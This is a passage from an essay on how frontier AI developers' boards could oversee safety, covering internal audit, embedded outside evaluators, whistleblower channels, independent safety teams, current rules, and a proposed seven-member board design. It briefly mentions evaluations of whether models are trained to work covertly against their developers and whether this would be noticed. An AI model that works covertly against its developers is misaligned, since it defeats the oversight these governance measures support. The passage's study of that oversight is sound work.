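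Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practice. Capture would be easier if the chief executive could decide the head auditor's pay, so the safety committee should appoint her and set her pay, and her dismissal should require its agreement. The committee would also have to ask her whether the thresholds made sense, because the biological threshold would pass an audit that checked only whether staff had followed the framework.

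*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers whether employees or outsiders should do the audits, since independence may conflict with information security. It also considers how often to audit, because frequent audits disrupt the company and the findings of infrequent ones go out of date. When a developer releases a model every few weeks, auditors might learn more by examining a few randomly chosen releases than by reviewing everything once a year.

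Part-time directors also need people to read the audits and test records for them. American law lets the audit committees of listed companies hire their own advisers at the company's expense, and a board could give its safety committee the same right. Two or three full-time analysts and a virologist on call would cost a large developer very little. The committee should choose them itself, because advisers who hope for more work from managers may be as reluctant to annoy them as employees are.

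Directors can get information most easily from the scientist himself. California's SB 53 gives employees who work on severe risks some protection if they report dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with directors at least once a quarter. Contacting a committee member directly would be quicker, and the scientist could explain his evidence to someone with time to ask about it.

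Staff will use such a channel only if they feel safe. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a scientist who has followed the story may hesitate to send test records to a director. To reassure staff, the board could state in advance that employees may show directors any safety record, and require the committee's consent before the company dismisses anyone who has done so.

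### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let some of them work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". The arrangements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

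*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms under which Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models any incentive to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if models did. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and the evaluators can tell readers how the removals affect their conclusions.

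Mowshowitz thinks the assessments are worth having but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That check is among the things directors most need from an outsider. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Some restrictions on access are reasonable, since anyone with an employee's access could take valuable secrets to a competitor.

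Outside reviewers are also limited by time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. More time would not solve everything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

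Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already had a commercial partnership, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has more to lose from a hostile report than a nonprofit with its own funding, though Faculty may still do honest work.

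Both developers have also argued with evaluators about what the evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October the companies were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

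Directors could receive unredacted reports before that dispute ends. They are already entitled to see the company's secrets and have a duty to protect them, so the case for redacting a public report doesn't apply to the safety committee's copy. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The committee could use that time well if it got the full draft on the same day as management.

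Some researchers propose something more like a financial audit. AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, published a proposal with 47 co-authors that defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They argue that credible audits need deep access. If auditors stated the level of assurance, directors would at least know how far they could rely on a clean report.

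### Protecting the people who run the tests

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, traces capture to a lower level of the company. Under OpenAI's framework at the time, management appointed the safety advisory group after consulting the board, and the group's members changed every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it depended for information on people the chief executive had chosen.

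Caputo would model AI developers' safety teams on American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. It also funds itself from interest on government securities, so it doesn't rely on Congress for money. At an AI developer, the board would have to approve appointments to the safety teams, team members would be protected against removal, and the company would set aside money for their work that didn't depend on its growth. A tester could then report an awkward result without risking her salary.

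One drawback is slower decisions, as Caputo acknowledges. He also thinks governments would still need to regulate. Another drawback is that a team with secure jobs can become attached to its own framework. If the testing staff wrote the biological threshold, protecting them from the chief executive also protects them from a board that thinks the threshold is wrong. A company could reduce this risk by protecting the people who run the tests and giving the people who draft thresholds short, fixed terms, though in a small team the same people may do both.

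### What the rules ask of boards

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what a company must publish and report, and have been much less specific about who reviews it.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What it asks of the board | Who reviews the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers choose whether to sign, but the AI Act's duties behind it have applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | A board committee or another independent body oversees severe risks and receives assurance about how the company manages them | The company, at least yearly; internal audit or an equivalent supports the assurance |
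| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Directors receive employees' reports of danger at least quarterly | The company, at least yearly, with published reasons for material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Mainly that the company publish a framework and follow it | The company |
| White House accord | No | An independent committee oversees controls, receives auditors' reports and makes sure that staff fix problems | An outside auditor checks whether controls work as intended |

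The European code comes closest to addressing the problem of directors judging a framework they helped write, because it separates the people who own a risk from those who assure the board about how the company handles it. But a director who helped draft a threshold could still sit on the committee that receives the assurance. Meta has declined to sign the code, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter. Illinois's SB 315 deals with annual audits, which address directors' lack of information more than their involvement in writing the framework. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will not find a threshold set at the wrong level.

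The White House accord has the same gap, because auditors under it check only whether controls are "operating as intended". The accord is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), and it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The promise to have a board committee may still change something at xAI, whose chief executive signed it although the company's framework doesn't mention a board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, even though Microsoft already has a committee of independent directors that covers AI.

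None of these rules clearly requires that a framework be reviewed by people who did not write it. A company that wants that separation will have to create it itself.

### A design for a seven-member board

If three members of a seven-person board helped to design the framework, three others cleared releases under it, and the seventh is the chief executive, every director has a stake in the outcome of an accident review. The design in the table therefore has only one director advise on drafting and keeps two in reserve for such reviews.

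| Directors | What they do | What they stay out of |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Presents management's proposals and votes on the framework | Decisions to delay a release; incident reviews |
| Former model tester | Questions staff while they draft and sees the options they reject | Writing thresholds; votes on the framework; incident reviews |
| Virologist from a public health laboratory, retired hospital executive, and engineer from another hazardous industry | Form the safety committee, which hears complaints, clears releases and votes on the framework | Drafting; incident reviews |
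| Former accident investigator and a lawyer who chairs the board | Review incidents with investigators they hire themselves | Drafting; releases; votes on the framework |

Staff write the framework, and four directors vote on it: the chief executive and the three committee members. If they split evenly over two versions of a threshold, the stricter one stands. Loosening a threshold takes published reasons and three votes, so at least two committee members have to agree. Any two committee members can delay a release for 90 days. The company would have to write these rules into its charter, because otherwise a majority of the board could set them aside.

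Suppose the scientist takes his complaint to the head of internal audit, who passes it to the committee. The former tester writes down what she knows, including that staff dropped the test with biologists. The three committee members then record their views anonymously, and the hospital executive learns that one colleague shares his doubts. The two of them delay the next release while staff run the missing test. If the result supports the scientist but the chief executive and the engineer still oppose a change, the vote is 2–2 and the threshold becomes stricter.

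If a model causes harm anyway, the two reserve directors take over. They neither helped with the threshold nor cleared the release, but they also start out knowing the least, so they should receive the audit reports throughout the year. The former tester should also give them her evidence before they form a view.

Separating the company's designers from its reviewers would do little if every committee member relied on the same bad summary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three members independently has a 70% chance of recognising the problem from the full records. The chance that at least two recognise it is about 78%. If they see only a summary that omits the problem 40% of the time, that chance falls to about 47%.

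Separation could also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. The former tester's questions may turn into suggestions that staff copy into the text, and she may tell the engineer over dinner what she thinks of the scientist. Rotation would help at first, but after several rounds most long-serving directors would have advised on a draft or cleared a release. The company would then need new directors with rare skills, and if the virologist left, it might take months to find another with enough time to serve.

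At a company like Meta, the founder could also undo the arrangement by replacing the other six directors with people who would never send a threshold back for revision.
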